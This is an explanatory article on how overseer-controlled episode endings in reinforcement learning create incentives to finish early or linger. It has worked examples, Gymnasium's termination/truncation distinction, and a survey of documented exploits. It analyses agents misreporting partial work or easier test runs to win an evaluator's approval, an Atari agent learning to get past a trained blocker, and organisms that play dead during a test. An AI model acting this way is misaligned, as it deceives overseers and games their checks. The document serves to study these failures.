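# Overseer-controlled episode endings and the incentive to finish early

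## What changes when an overseer decides when an episode ends?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent receives a number called a reward for its actions, and over many attempts, called episodes, it shifts toward the actions that brought more reward. A board game's rules determine when an episode ends, and a robot simulation often ends after a set number of steps. An overseer, either a person or a second AI model, can also watch the agent and decide when to stop it. The agent's behaviour can then influence when the episode ends. An agent trained for reward may learn to bring about a premature closure, an ending that comes before the work is done or before the overseer has seen enough to judge it.

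Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a command that uses this kind of overseer. The user types a completion condition, such as all tests in a certain folder passing. Each time the agent finishes a turn, a second, smaller model reads the condition and the conversation so far and judges the condition not yet met, met, or impossible to satisfy. A verdict of "not yet met" sends the agent back to work, and either of the others ends the loop. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), the purpose is to keep the working agent from deciding what is good enough, since it might stop too soon.

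The evaluating model runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only from what the agent has put into the conversation. The agent can repair the code, run the tests and let the output appear in the transcript, or it can run an easier subset of the tests and describe the result as if it covered the whole folder. If the evaluator believes the description, both routes lead to the same verdict and the same ending, and the dishonest one may well be shorter. Running the command does not itself train the agent. This becomes a problem for training when verdicts like these feed into the reward, because the agent then gets the same reward for persuading the evaluator as for finishing the job.

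### Reward, return and value

The rule by which an agent chooses its next action is its policy, usually a neural network. The policy takes in the current situation, the state, and puts out an action. Training does not adjust it to maximise the next reward alone. What counts is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, and most formulations give later rewards less weight through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

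Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, three successive rewards of 1 add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The value of a state is the average return from following the policy from that state onward. Many training methods learn an estimate of this value alongside the policy.

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets the discount factor γ as an assumption that the interaction will end at the next step with probability 1 − γ. If γ = 0.9, the chance of ending is one in ten at every step, whatever the agent does. When an overseer decides when the episode ends, that chance depends on what the agent does, so a policy can learn to influence it.

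The vocabulary carries over to language models with small changes. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as the policy, the prompt plus the text so far as the state, and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action. An episode is a whole response. The reward is typically zero until the response is complete, when a checker or a scoring model assigns a number, and γ is commonly 1.

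Under those settings, delay is not penalized. *Termination Lag* (2026), a study of coding agents, gives the example of two agents that make the same correct edit at step 10. One submits immediately, and the other spends 40 more steps rerunning tests and reviewing its changes. A benchmark that scores only the final code gives both the same score. An agent scored this way has a reason to finish early only if something else provides one, such as a penalty for each step or a judge whose good opinion might not last.

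### The absorbing state

The standard way to compare returns from episodes of different lengths is to add an absorbing state. When an episode ends, the agent enters this state, which it can never leave and where every reward is zero. An episode with rewards 1, 1, 1 becomes the endless sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, ..., which has the same sum.

This gives the time after an ending a value of zero, and whether zero is attractive depends on what it replaces. With γ = 0.9 again, an agent that would earn 1 at every step forever has a return of 10, so an ending after three steps, which leaves it with 2.71, is a large loss. An agent that receives −1 at every step has a return of −10 if it goes on forever and −2.71 if the episode ends after three steps, so it gains from the ending whether or not the work is done. An agent has an incentive to finish early when it gets more if the episode ends now than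 it can expect if the episode goes on.

### Termination and truncation

Gymnasium, an open-source library that gives reinforcement learning environments a common interface, reports two kinds of episode ending because not all endings should set the value of the future to zero. The paper *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) defines termination as an ending that depends on the state the agent has reached, typically success or failure at the task. Truncation happens when time runs out on an episode that could have continued. The learning algorithm counts the future as worth nothing after a termination, but after a truncation it uses its own estimate of what the last state was worth, a step known as bootstrapping.

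Their example is a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the policy should optimise for exactly that many laps, and there is no penalty if the car would crash just past the line. If the finish is a truncation, the policy has reason to drive as though the race continued, giving up some reward within the laps to approach the end more safely. The track and rewards are the same in both cases, so the difference in driving comes entirely from how the algorithm treats the last moment.

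Gymnasium's predecessor sent the same "done" signal whether an episode had truly ended or been cut off, and many programmers treated every "done" as a true ending. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains why the library's maintainers split the signal. It reports that in July 2022, only one of the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a widely used learning algorithm, handled the distinction correctly.

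An overseer's stop is harder to classify than a time limit because Gymnasium's own material contains two tests that give different results for it. Towers and colleagues classify endings by whether they depend on state or time. An overseer who stops the agent because of what it has just done is reacting to the state, which suggests a termination. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* instead classifies endings by whether the condition is part of the task's formal definition. A robot's fall is part of that definition, but leaving the permitted area is not, so the guide counts leaving as a truncation even though it has nothing to do with time. A time limit counts as a termination if the task includes it, in which case the agent must be able to observe how much time remains. By this test, a human who halts the agent from outside the task has truncated the episode.

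Neither truncation nor termination is a satisfactory label when an overseer ends an episode. When a passenger takes the wheel from a self-driving car and the programmer records a truncation, the algorithm adds the estimated value of the rest of the ride, so the passenger's objection has little or no effect on the return. If the programmer records a termination, the algorithm counts the future as zero. This acts as a penalty for a car that earns reward per kilometre but as a reward for a car that is penalised for every minute on the road, even though the passenger meant the same thing in both cases.

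Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, built a formal model for interruptions of this sort. An observer attaches a hidden cost to each thing the agent does, and the costs add up. At step h the observer ends the episode with probability

ρ(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₕ − b), where ρ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The number b sets how patient the observer is at the outset. With b = 4, the chance of a stop at each step is about 2% when no costs have accumulated and 50% when accumulated costs reach 4. Costs can also be negative, so good driving can lower the chance of a stop. After a stop, the agent stays in an absorbing state with zero reward, as in a termination. But the decision to stop depends on the whole history of the episode, while in the standard theory the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore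 add the accumulated cost to the state. The agent never sees the costs, so it has to estimate them from the steps at which the observer did and did not intervene.

All rewards in the model lie between 0 and 1, so ending an episode early can only take reward away from the agent. The agent therefore does best to keep the observer content. If the rewards were negative, the agent would instead benefit from annoying the observer into ending the episode, because that would spare it further negative rewards.

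### Who holds the stop

A walking robot's episode can end as part of the task, when the robot falls over, and this doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It can also end at a time limit, when the simulator halts the robot after a fixed number of steps. The robot cannot make that limit come earlier or later.

The agent can also decide for itself when an episode ends. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommended giving every navigation agent an action called "DONE". Some earlier test protocols ended the episode and declared success as soon as the agent came close enough to the goal, even if it got there by chance. With the new action, evaluators measure the agent's position when it declares itself finished, and an agent that never does so fails. The agent chooses when to stop but doesn't have to persuade anyone that it has succeeded, because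 the simulator computes its distance to the goal. Stopping short of the goal is therefore simply a mistake. Language models can similarly end a response by producing a special token.

An overseer who ends an episode may or may not also judge the agent's performance. For example, a passenger who takes the wheel does not grade the driving, but the agent loses the rest of the ride. In debate, an oversight method where two experts argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do, ending the session can also deliver the verdict. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with human debaters in which the judge stated a probability for each answer on every turn, then chose to continue or end the session. Ending it submitted the current probabilities as the final decision, and each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm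 of the probability on their own answer.

Here a single decision by the overseer sets both when the episode ends and what the reward is. A debater whose answer the judge currently puts at 80% would score −0.32 if the judge stopped now. If the opponent's next speech lowered that to 50%, the score would be −1. The debater therefore has a reason to want the session to end now, even though the scoring gives no bonus for speed. The coding agent at the start of this section is in a similar position whenever its reward depends on the verdict, because the evaluator approves the work and ends it at the same time.

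Working systems often give several parties the power to end an episode. Anthropic's guide to agent loops describes some loops that stop when the agent judges the task complete, some that stop when an evaluator agrees or the agent reaches a maximum number of turns, and some that run until the user cancels them. A log of short sessions from such a system is hard to interpret without knowing who or what ended each one.

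### An incentive, an early ending and a trained habit

Three claims about early endings are easy to confuse: that an agent has an incentive to bring the ending forward, that episodes do end too early, and that training led the policy to cause those early endings. The incentive follows from the reward and the stopping rule, so we can show that it exists before training an agent. Training may never produce a policy that acts on it.

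Judging whether episodes end too early requires examining actual sessions against a standard for "too early". *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) provides one for coding agents. It defines premature handoff as stopping before the agent has gathered enough evidence or tried to recover from an error, and over-persistence as continuing to spend its budget after the evidence shows that it needs outside help. A step count cannot distinguish good stopping from bad, because the right time to stop depends on what the agent has learned by then.

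AI agents sometimes stop too early and sometimes too late. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents work through a patient's case in many steps, most incomplete runs ended because the agent stopped, and only 219 reached the limit on actions. Only 3% of the early finishes contained no work. Agents typically started the case and left it unfinished, and they often reported it as complete. *Termination Lag* found the reverse among coding agents, which kept working after their code passed the tests. Recent models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed the same delay. So AI agents have no general tendency to stop early that an overseer's presence would have to explain.

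Early endings also have causes unrelated to reward. When the testers gave agents in *BABA-Bench* a verified route through the case, the pass rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. Most of those agents had probably stopped because they could not find a route themselves. Early endings can also happen without a judge. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended tasks too early as it neared its context limit, the most text it can take in at once. The engineers responded by resetting the context.

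To show that training produced the behaviour, one has to change the reward or the stopping rule, hold everything else fixed and observe what the policy learns. *SWE-Master* (2026) makes roughly this comparison, but for training episodes cut off by a limit on turns, time or context rather than by an overseer. An earlier project, DeepSWE, had recommended giving such episodes zero reward and leaving them out of the policy update. On SWE-Master's model, this made the reward decline until training collapsed. A different reward scheme, applied to the same starting model, gave steady improvement and longer episodes. The treatment of cut-off episodes can therefore change how long a trained agent works. The test for an overseer is stricter because the effect has to pass through the overseer's decision. Training would have to increase whatever makes the overseer stop sooner, and the increase should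 disappear when an early stop no longer raises the reward.

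## When does a learner gain from an earlier ending?

Suppose an agent takes an action and collects a reward r, after which the overseer ends the episode with probability h. If the episode ends, the agent gets the ending value E, which includes any reward that comes with the overseer's verdict. If it goes on, the agent can expect the continuation value V. Both lie one step ahead, so the discount factor γ applies to them, and the action is worth

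r + γ[hE + (1 − h)V].

Rearranging gives r + γV + γh(E − V), where h appears only in the last term. A higher chance of a stop therefore raises the value of the action exactly when E exceeds V, and the gain is the increase in h times γ(E − V). With γ = 1, E = 0.8 and V = 0.6, raising h from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

V depends on how well the agent would use the remaining time, so two agents in the same situation can have opposite incentives. A coding agent that would probably fix the last bug has a high V and loses from an early stop, while one that would probably fail has a low V and may gain from it. The incentive to end early can therefore be strongest early in training, when the policy is still bad at the later parts of the task. If it learns to end episodes then, it gets little practice at those parts, which may keep its V low.

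If a stop brings no verdict and no further reward, E is zero and the expression becomes r + γ(1 − h)V. The overseer then has the same effect as a lower discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and a 5% chance of a stop at each step, the agent weighs the next step by about 0.94. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) proves that this link between discounting and the chance of an ending also holds when the chance changes from step to step. An agent that cannot influence the overseer may therefore still hurry to collect rewards before a stop, so haste alone is weak evidence that a policy has learned to cause the stop.

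### Actions that change more than the stop

The rate γ(E − V) assumes that the agent can change h without changing r, E or V. Real actions seldom change h alone. Suppose the agent in the example raises h from 0.5 to 0.8 by pressing the overseer to finish, and this irritates the overseer enough to lower E from 0.8 to 0.7. The bracket falls from 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68, so the agent loses by bringing the ending forward, even though E still exceeds V.

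The side effects can also be good. Running the complete test suite gives the overseer grounds to stop and improves the verdict, so h and E rise together, as the system's designers hope. Some actions also change V. In the model by Tennenholtz and colleagues, where an observer's dissatisfaction accumulates, an action that adds to it also raises the chance of a stop at every later step. The sign of E − V gives only the direction of h's effect, so to predict which of two actions an agent will learn, one has to work out the whole expression for each.

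### Adding a constant to every reward

Designers often add a small penalty per step to save time, or a small bonus to keep an agent active. If every episode lasts exactly T steps, adding a constant k to each reward adds kT to every policy's undiscounted return, so the ranking of policies stays the same even if some rewards change sign. *Machine Learning Worksheet 6*, a university exercise sheet, asks students to prove this for fixed-length episodes.

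Once the agent can affect the episode's length, adding a constant k to the reward at each step can change which policy is better, even though it looks like a change of units. The constant adds k times the expected number of steps to the return, and that number differs between policies. For example, if one policy finishes in 2 steps with a return of 5 and another finishes in 6 steps with a return of 7, their returns become 5 + 2k and 7 + 6k. The longer policy is better when k is above −0.5, and the shorter one is better when k is below −0.5.

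The reversal happens because the agent stops receiving the constant when the episode ends, and the reward in the absorbing state stays at zero. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) analysed this effect for an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises expected reward. They defined death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions, and proved that the agent values death exactly as it values the absorbing state. If no reward is ever negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, provided some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best. The shift would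 be harmless if the designer explicitly included the death state in the model and shifted its reward too.

Martin and colleagues also studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that has to learn what kind of environment it is in. AIXI never observes its own death, so its estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually takes falls toward zero, even if the true risk is high. Ordinary reinforcement learning removes this obstacle because training covers thousands of episodes and the algorithm learns from how each one ended. A policy can therefore learn what an ending is worth and what tends to cause it.

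A reward function learned from people's choices can add a constant to every reward without anyone having chosen it. In the usual method, people compare two short clips of behaviour, and the algorithm fits a reward function under which the preferred clip tends to have the higher total. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses clips of equal length, so adding k to every reward raises both totals by the same amount, and the comparisons cannot determine k. The paper proves that this method is not guaranteed to recover a reward function with the correct optimal policies when episodes can differ in length. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a related problem, in which an arbitrary constant can determine whether ending the episode is desirable. One solution it gives is to include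 the absorbing state when fitting the rewards, which gives them a fixed zero point.

Bonuses for progress can have a similar effect. A common method assigns each state a potential Φ, a rough measure of how promising it is, and adds a bonus of γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) at each step. Over an episode of n steps, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). The second term is the same for every policy. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that the first term can change the best policy because it depends on where the episode ends. The first term also depends on when the episode ends. With γ = 0.95 and a final potential of 1, it is 0.90 after 2 steps and 0.74 after 6. The difference disappears if the designer sets the potential to zero at every ending.

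### The gridworld

The best-known illustration of a step penalty comes from *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter in Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. An agent moves on a grid four squares wide and three high, with one square blocked. It starts in the bottom left corner, and two squares on the right edge are exits, worth +1 and −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. The agent collects the same reward R for each step it spends in a non-exit square, and rewards are not discounted.

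In the standard version R is −0.04, and the agent takes the long way round to the good exit because the short way passes beside the bad one. The third edition of the textbook gives the best policy for several other ranges of R. With a penalty between about 0.09 and 0.43 per step, the agent takes the shortcut and accepts the risk of slipping into the bad exit. With a penalty above about 1.6, it heads for the nearest exit even if that exit is worth −1. With a penalty below about 0.02, it takes no risk, and beside the bad exit it walks into a wall repeatedly until a slip carries it to safety.

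The largest threshold is easiest to understand from the square next to the bad exit, where the good exit is one move further away. If moves never slipped, the agent could leave at once for −1 or incur one more step penalty and leave for +1. The exits differ by 2, so it would choose the bad one as soon as the step penalty exceeded 2. Slipping lowers the threshold because the route to the good exit takes longer on average and can still end in the bad one.

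*Making Complex Decisions* includes an exercise to prove that the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with R, the reward per step. The value is the policy's expected exit reward plus R times its expected number of steps. Plotted against R, each policy's value is a straight line whose slope is the expected episode length, and the best policy at any R is the one with the highest line there. This explains why behaviour changes at sharp thresholds. It also shows that the expected episode length of the best policy never rises as the step penalty grows.

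A constant that applies exactly once to every route does not change which route is best. Hahsler's *MDP*, a worked version of the same grid, subtracts 0.04 for each move that does not reach an exit, whereas the textbook subtracts it for each square the agent occupies before reaching an exit. The start square is worth 0.745 under Hahsler's convention and 0.705 under the textbook's. The two totals differ by the same 0.04 for every route from a given square, so the best moves are identical.

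### Working for approval

An overseer's verdict depends on how the work looks, whereas the grid's exits have fixed values. Suppose approval gives a reward of 1, rejection ends the episode with a reward of 0, and each turn subtracts c. The agent can do the full work, which takes 6 turns and wins approval with probability 0.9, or write a polished summary of partial work, which takes 2 turns and wins approval with probability 0.75. With no discounting, the expected return is 0.9 − 6c for the full work and 0.75 − 2c for the summary, so the summary gives the higher return when c exceeds 0.0375.

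An agent that has finished the summary after two turns can submit it for an expected E of 0.75 or continue for a V of 0.9 − 4c, where c is the penalty per turn. It gains by submitting early if c is above 0.15/4 = 0.0375, which is the gap in approval divided by the number of turns saved. If the overseer approved the summary only 30% of the time, this threshold would rise to 0.6/4 = 0.15. If the overseer could not tell the summary from the result of continuing, the threshold would fall to zero, and any penalty per turn would favour the summary.

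Discounting can produce the same preference without a per-turn penalty. The reward for the full work arrives four turns later, so the summary is worth more when 0.9γ⁴ is less than 0.75, or when γ is below about 0.955. Language models are usually trained with γ = 1, so for them this pressure more likely comes from a per-turn penalty or something equivalent. With γ = 1 and no penalty (c = 0), the full work is better by 0.15.

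That last result depends on rejection being final. In a loop like the one in Claude Code, where an unmet condition sends the agent back to work, the agent loses much less from a failed summary. Suppose a rejected agent can spend four more turns completing the work and still get approval with probability 0.9. Trying the summary first is then worth 0.75 − 2c + 0.25 × (0.9 − 4c), or 0.975 − 3c.

| Cost per turn | Full work | Summary, rejection final | Summary first, then full work if rejected |
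|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.975 |
| 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.915 |
| 0.0375 | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.863 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.825 |

If the agent can submit again after a rejection, it does better to submit the summary first, even when extra turns carry no penalty. Three quarters of episodes then end with the work incomplete. This calculation assumes that rejecting the summary doesn't make the overseer more suspicious of the second submission. If it did, the incentive to submit the summary first would be weaker.

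### Scrutiny, resets and shared budgets

An agent can also gain from an early ending when the overseer's verdict would get worse with time. Suppose the overseer knows only that 80% of submissions that look like this one are sound, and the reward equals its estimate of the chance that the work is sound. If the episode ends now, the reward is 0.8. A closer check would always reveal the truth, so the reward after it would be 1 for sound work and 0 for flawed work. The average is still 0.8, so a policy that cannot tell whether its work is sound gains nothing on average by avoiding the check. A policy that can tell gains 0.8 by ending the episode before the check when its work is flawed, and loses 0.2 by doing so when its work is sound.

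This incentive arises because the agent knows something the overseer doesn't, and it applies in the cases where checking matters most. It may be partly self-limiting, because if agents regularly push to finish when their submissions are flawed, an attentive overseer can learn to treat the push as a warning, which lowers E. A debater who expects the opponent's next speech to be damaging has a similar incentive to get the judge to stop early.

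The agent may also be better off in the state that follows an ending. In most training setups, the next episode's rewards do not count toward the current return, so a reset to the starting position is worth nothing to the agent. Some systems instead keep a single running total of reward, and a person or script returns the agent to the start whenever it gets stuck. The ending value is then the value of the starting state, minus any penalty for the reset. If a robot wedged in a corner can expect a return of 2 from where it is and 5 from the start, it gains 3 by provoking a reset, and a penalty of more than 3 would remove the incentive. An agent playing the video game Road Runner had a similar reason to lose a life, because doing so kept it on an easier level.

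A budget shared across several tasks creates an incentive to finish early even with no turn cost, no discounting and final rejections. If the agent in the approval example has 12 turns and a long queue of similar tasks, it can do the full work on two of them and expect 1.8 approvals, or submit six summaries and expect 4.5. That is 0.15 approvals per turn for the full work and 0.375 for summaries. If the queue holds only two tasks, the agent has time to do the full work on both, which yields 1.8 expected approvals against 1.5 for summaries. The incentive comes from the value of the turns on other tasks, so it can't be seen in the reward for any single task. Leaving a task early can also be the right use of a shared budget, for instance when the task is hopeless. It is a fault here only because the overseer approves summaries that should not have passed.

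### Rewards for staying

When V exceeds E, by the same formula, the agent gains by lowering h and keeping the episode going. If R is positive in the gridworld, the best policy avoids both exits, even the one worth +1, because the agent can collect reward forever. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, draws this policy square by square. Any move is fine in most squares, but next to either exit the agent has to move directly away from it. Adversarial imitation, which trains an agent on a learned score for how closely it resembles a demonstrator, can favor longer episodes if the score is always positive, or shorter ones if it is always negative.

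Suppose the approval example had a bonus b for each turn instead of a turn cost. An agent whose completed work would win approval with probability 0.9 can submit it now, or collect b and submit it one turn later. Waiting has the higher expected return when b + 0.9γ > 0.9, which requires b > 0.9(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a bonus just over 0.009 is enough. The same comparison holds on every later turn, so the agent never submits unless something else limits the episode. If there is a known turn limit, it submits at the last opportunity.

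The scale of the verdict can have this effect without any bonus. Suppose the reward is 0 for approval and −1 for rejection, each 1 lower than before. With γ = 1, the full work is still worth 0.15 more than the summary. With γ = 0.95, the summary was worth more on the original scale, but now the full work is worth about −0.07 and the summary about −0.23. The agent no longer has an incentive to submit the summary instead of the full work, but it would do better than either by never submitting anything, which gives 0.

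## Which exploits of episode endings have been documented?

In the video game Road Runner, the player controls a bird that eats birdseed for points and loses a life when a coyote catches it. Agents trained on the game's score often learn to let the coyote kill them at a precise moment on level 1, so that they can replay part of the level and earn more points than they would on level 2. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) studied this behavior in *Trial without Error* and called it the Score Exploit. Level 2 takes a long time to master, so a half-trained agent has a lower continuation value if it moves on than if it dies.

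Saunders and colleagues added a human overseer to the game, which otherwise has only a rule about what happens after a death. For 4.5 hours, a researcher watched a slowed-down game, replaced any action about to cost a life on level 1 with a safe one, and penalized the agent for trying it. The researchers then trained an image classifier, called the blocker, to imitate these decisions, and used it to oversee the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

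The first blocker prevented most deaths early in training, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent moving along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. That position looks unlike the rest of the game, which is presumably why the blocker missed it. Missed deaths brought no penalty, so the old incentive returned. The agent needed no information about the blocker to learn this behavior, because random exploration produced a death that the blocker missed and the extra points reinforced it.

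The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. Deaths fell from one per 500 frames to one per 10,000, compared with one per 200 for an agent without oversight.

A high death rate alone would not have established the exploit. The rate had also spiked several times earlier in the run, but reward fell during those spikes, so Saunders and colleagues attributed them to other failures of the blocker. They also trained an unblocked comparison agent, with a penalty for dying larger than anything it could earn in an episode. This agent had no incentive to die, yet at random times it got stuck in a policy that led to a quick death. In Pong, where the forbidden act was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen, they found that similar lapses occurred because the network stopped trying the forbidden action, gradually forgot what it had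 learned about the penalty, and then tried the action again.

The blocker could veto actions but could not end an episode. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn to get past a trained overseer and reach an ending that increases its reward, not that an agent can persuade an overseer to end the episode.

### Other games and simulations

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title term for behaviour that satisfies an objective as literally stated but not its purpose. Their public list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, includes several systems that caused an ending or interruption and several that avoided one.

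| Task | Intended behaviour | What the system did | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Keep playing well | Paused the game indefinitely when about to lose | Avoided an ending |
| Bubble Bobble | Move through the level | Died in order to reappear at the respawn point | Caused a lost life |
| Simulated football | Score against the goalkeeper | Kicked the ball out, so that the goalkeeper had to throw it in and left a clear shot | Caused an interruption |
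| Strategy game | Win matches | Crashed the game, since losers were more likely to be eliminated | Caused an ending |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Go on to the next level | Used a bug to stay in the treasure room and collect points | Avoided an ending |
| Q*bert | Play through the game | Lured an opponent off a cliff for enough points to gain an extra life, again and again | Avoided an ending |
| Pancake robot | Make pancakes | Threw the pancake as high as possible to keep it off the ground | Delayed an ending |

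A fixed rule of the game or simulator determined what happened in each of these cases. The football player gained from an interruption because play resumed from a better position, much as a stuck robot can gain from a reset. The Tetris program gained nothing from an ending, so it found an action that prevented one. Krakovna and colleagues also describe a boat-racing agent that received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course. Its designers wanted it to finish quickly, but it circled, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

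The Q*bert and strategy-game players were produced by evolutionary methods, which keep the better scorers in a population and vary them, rather than by reinforcement learning. The list's entries are only a sentence or two long and can omit details. According to the Road Runner entry, the agent died to avoid losing on level 2, but Saunders and colleagues explain the deaths by the extra points on level 1. People contribute examples because they are striking, so we cannot use the list to estimate how common such exploits are.

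One entry has something closer to an overseer. A researcher wanted to limit how fast digital organisms replicated. After each mutation, his program tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and "play dead" during it. When he randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up replication, so some passed and went on replicating faster. A person designed and revised this test, but the program decided each case by a fixed rule.

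### When resemblance to an expert is the reward

The most closely analysed exploits of episode endings come from adversarial imitation learning, which trains an agent from an expert's demonstrations without a hand-written reward. A classifier, called the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given state and action came from the expert. The agent's reward is computed from D and is higher when its behaviour looks like the expert's. The discriminator keeps training on the agent's latest attempts, which makes it harder to fool.

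In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) compared three formulas that designers commonly use to turn D into a reward, and found that each has a side effect on endings. The table gives the reward per step under each formula, using base-10 logarithms.

| Formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| log D | −1.00 | −0.30 | −0.05 |
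| log D − log(1 − D) | −0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |

The usual implementations give the absorbing state a reward of zero. An agent rewarded with −log(1 − D), which is always positive, therefore has an incentive to prolong the episode, while an agent rewarded with log D, which is always negative, has an incentive to end it early.

The mixed formula, log D − log(1 − D), can give positive or negative rewards. An untrained agent behaves so differently from the expert that the classifier easily distinguishes them, and most of the agent's rewards are negative. If D is 0.1 throughout, the total reward is −1.9 for two steps and −48 for fifty, using base-10 logarithms. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained this way commonly learn to end episodes early at the start of training, before they have learned to imitate anything.

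Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the incentive to linger with a task that has only three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. Suppose the agent currently makes one detour, going from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The classifier compares how often each move occurs:

- The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the agent's. D is therefore 1/2, and −log(1 − D) gives a reward of 0.301.
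- The move from 2 to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the agent's. D is 2/3, and the reward is 0.477.
- Only the agent moves back from 2 to 1. D is 0, and so is the reward.

With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.301 + 0.99 × 0.477 = 0.77. The detour has a return of 0.301 + 0 + 0.980 × 0.301 + 0.970 × 0.477 = 1.06. The agent therefore gets a higher return than the expert by taking a detour the expert never takes. The expert's route would have the higher return only if the reward for moving from 1 to 2 were less than about 0.01. Using natural logarithms would multiply all the rewards by about 2.3 and leave the ranking unchanged.

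Going back and forth forever is better still, with a return of about 15. As the agent finished less often, the classifier would raise the reward for the final move, but only slowly. If the agent made 98 detours before each finish, that reward would be 2, still far less than the agent could get by continuing to go back and forth.

Experiments show that these biases can strongly affect a trained policy. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls into a bad pose. They used −log(1 − D) as the reward but left the classifier untrained, so D was always 0.5 and every step earned the same reward. The agent saw no demonstrations, yet it reached about a third of the expert's score, because a constant reward for each step is enough to teach a robot to stay up. The same formula failed completely on tasks where a robot arm had to reach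 or push a block quickly, even with 600 human demonstrations.

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, turned the three-state example into two tests. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third and end the episode. Each step is worth +1 in one test and −1 in the other, so the best policy keeps alternating in the first and ends the episode at once in the second. They tested three implementations of GAIL, the best-known adversarial imitation method. Two matched the expert when continuing was right but did worse than random when ending the episode was right. The third had the opposite bias. Each implementation would therefore look excellent on a benchmark that suited its bias.

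### Giving the absorbing state a learned reward

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to learn a reward for the time after an ending instead of assuming it is zero. They add the absorbing state that follows an ending to both the expert's and the agent's recorded episodes, mark it with an indicator, and have the classifier score it like any other state. If the expert's episodes end, the classifier scores the absorbing state as expert-like, and the agent earns a reward for being in it. An episode's return is then the rewards up to the last action plus the discounted rewards for staying in the absorbing state forever.

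In the three-state example, suppose the classifier cannot distinguish the agent from the expert once the episode has ended. Each step in the absorbing state then gives a reward of 0.301, the same as the move from 1 to 2. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route now has a return of 30.28 and the detour 29.98. The detour no longer has the higher return because the step back from 2 to 1 gives no reward, while a step in the absorbing state would have given 0.301.

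The absorbing state's value equals its reward divided by 1 − γ, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that training was much less stable when they used this formula directly than when they learned the value step by step. *LS-IQ* (2023), which works with a related family of imitation methods, uses the formula with a fixed maximum reward for the expert's absorbing states and a fixed minimum for the agent's.

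*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) supports the diagnosis. Without an explicit absorbing state, the always-positive reward formula did much better than the others on tasks whose episodes varied in length. Its advantage disappeared once the researchers added the state, which suggests that much of its earlier performance came from the sign of the reward rather than from imitation.

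Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, object that the remedy fails when a task can end in several ways. In their GoToDoor task, the agent faces four doors of different colours. Opening any door ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. Every ending leads to the same absorbing state, so an agent that opens the blue door then collects the same reward as one that opens the red door. The classifier can still give the wrong final move a lower reward, but this affects only one step, while the absorbing state can be worth as much as 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

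The experiments compared the remedy with the three formulas on GoToDoor and two similar tasks. In RedBlueDoors, the agent has to open the red door before the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red door is open. In DistShift, the agent has to reach a goal without touching lava, and touching either one ends the episode. The table gives the share of successful episodes, from 20 episodes for each of three training runs.

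| Method | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
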